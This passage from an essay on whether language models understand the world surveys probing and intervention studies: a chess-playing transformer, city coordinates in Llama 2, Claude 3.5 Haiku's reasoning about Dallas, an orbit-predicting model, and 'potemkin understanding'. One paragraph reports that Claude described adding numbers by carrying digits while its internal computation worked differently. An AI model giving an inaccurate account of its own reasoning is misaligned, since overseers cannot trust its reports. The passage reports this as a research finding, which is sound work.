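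The model chose legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and won 64 percent of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, rated about 1300. All 100 games that Karvonen checked had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't repeating old games. To find out whether it kept track of the pieces, he used probes, small programs like those Zhang and colleagues had trained on RoBERTa's internal activity.

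1. Partway through its calculation, the model's activity at a given point in the game consists of 512 numbers.
2. For each square, the probe multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and adds up the results. It does this 13 times with different weights, once for each kind of piece in each colour and once for an empty square.
3. It converts the 13 totals into probabilities, and the highest one is its answer.
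4. Training adjusts the weights on 10,000 games whose positions are known, and 10,000 other games test the result.

A probe this simple can't compute the position from a list of moves, so if it gives the right answer, the model must already have done most of that computation. Karvonen's best probe identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares correctly. The same method applied to a network with random parameters got 74.7 percent, presumably because many squares are usually empty or still hold their original pieces.

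He also found information about the players' skill in the model. Another probe classified the player with the white pieces as rated below 1550 or above 2050, and was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for a random network. The model was never given ratings, but a player's skill helps predict the next move.

A model might contain information without using it, so Karvonen changed the information to see whether the moves changed too. If the model was about to move a pawn, he subtracted the pattern for that pawn from the model's activity but didn't change the written moves. Without this subtraction, only about 41 percent of the model's moves would have been legal on a board without the pawn, mostly because the model kept moving the missing pawn. With it, 92 percent were legal. The method wasn't perfectly precise, and in one example it also made the model's record of its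 other pawns less distinct.

Changing the model's estimate of skill also affected how well it played. In games that began with 20 random moves, the model won only 16.7 percent against Stockfish, possibly because it estimated that the players were weak and predicted more weak play. Adding the pattern for a strong player raised its win rate to 43.2 percent. In ordinary games, the same change raised the win rate by less than three percentage points.

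So a model can learn about a board from text that never describes one. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that such models learn only which symbols tend to follow which. But chess is an unusually favourable case. The moves determine the position completely, and the rules define a knight entirely by what it can do. A bottle cap can therefore replace a lost knight, but it can't replace a hamburger, because a hamburger has to be edible.

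### Inside general language models

Researchers have found similar structures in models trained on ordinary text. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to estimate the latitude and longitude of cities from Llama 2's internal activity as it processed their names. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found internal activity that represented Texas, though the sentence doesn't name the state. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

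To answer the question about Dallas, the model combined two facts in the right order, much as a reader does when working out that Mr. Hug didn't live in Brooklyn. Lindsey and colleagues also found a more direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model partly relied on the association between the two names. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

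The same study found that the way the model had learned to add did not match the way it had learned to explain addition. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the sum while separately working out the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had reached 95, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

Another experiment from 2025 nearly tested Piantadosi and Hill's comparison with the moon. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict where planets would go next. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. Its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that fitted them best changed from one group of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned to predict orbits without using a general law. This doesn't contradict the chess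 result, because it is possible to predict an orbit without representing what causes it, whereas choosing legal chess moves is hard without tracking where the pieces are.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

The clearest evidence against understanding comes from models that can define a concept but not use it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that it didn't.

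Marina Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues reported this example in 2025, along with tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 percent of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40 percent of the time when asked to produce an example of it. The researchers called this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

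People also misapply concepts they can define. But teachers know the mistakes students usually make, so they can test a student with a few questions. Someone who can explain a rhyme scheme and recognize a bad rhyme can normally supply a good one. If models fail in combinations that people don't, we learn less about them from the same questions. A model that passes an examination written for people may therefore understand less than a person with the same score.

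The models also used many of the concepts correctly, so their mistakes don't show that they understood nothing. The best models of 2026 are well ahead of those in the study and probably make fewer such mistakes. If they do, Mancoridis and colleagues found a weakness of particular models rather than a limit on learning from text.

### What evidence can settle

In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the language researchers who responded agreed that a model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Their disagreement was therefore not about whether a model would have enough of either.

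Some of the disagreement is about facts. Researchers can test whether a model gives useful advice in a situation nobody has described before, whether it keeps track of who has the money in a story, and whether it uses a concept consistently. They can also look inside it for the facts its answers seem to depend on. The results so far suggest that models learn a good deal about the world from text, but that their knowledge is patchier than their fluency implies. Better models and better probes could change this assessment in either direction.

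Other parts of the disagreement depend on what people mean by "understand". Two people could agree on every answer a model gives and everything researchers have found inside it, and one could still say that understanding requires a connection to objects or an intention to communicate. More experiments wouldn't settle this, although they could show how much difference lacking that connection or intention makes in practice.

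Searle's position involves a question of fact as well, because in his later work he tied understanding to consciousness, and whether a computer has conscious experiences doesn't depend on the words people use. But he thought that once we know a computer works by rearranging symbols, its behaviour is no evidence of consciousness, so no answer about Mr. Hug could have changed his mind. He admitted that he couldn't prove a computer isn't conscious, any more than he could prove it of a chair. He also thought that building a conscious machine would first require finding out how the brain produces consciousness. Nobody has found this out, so we can't estimate how many doublings of capacity such a machine would need, or whether capacity matters at all.
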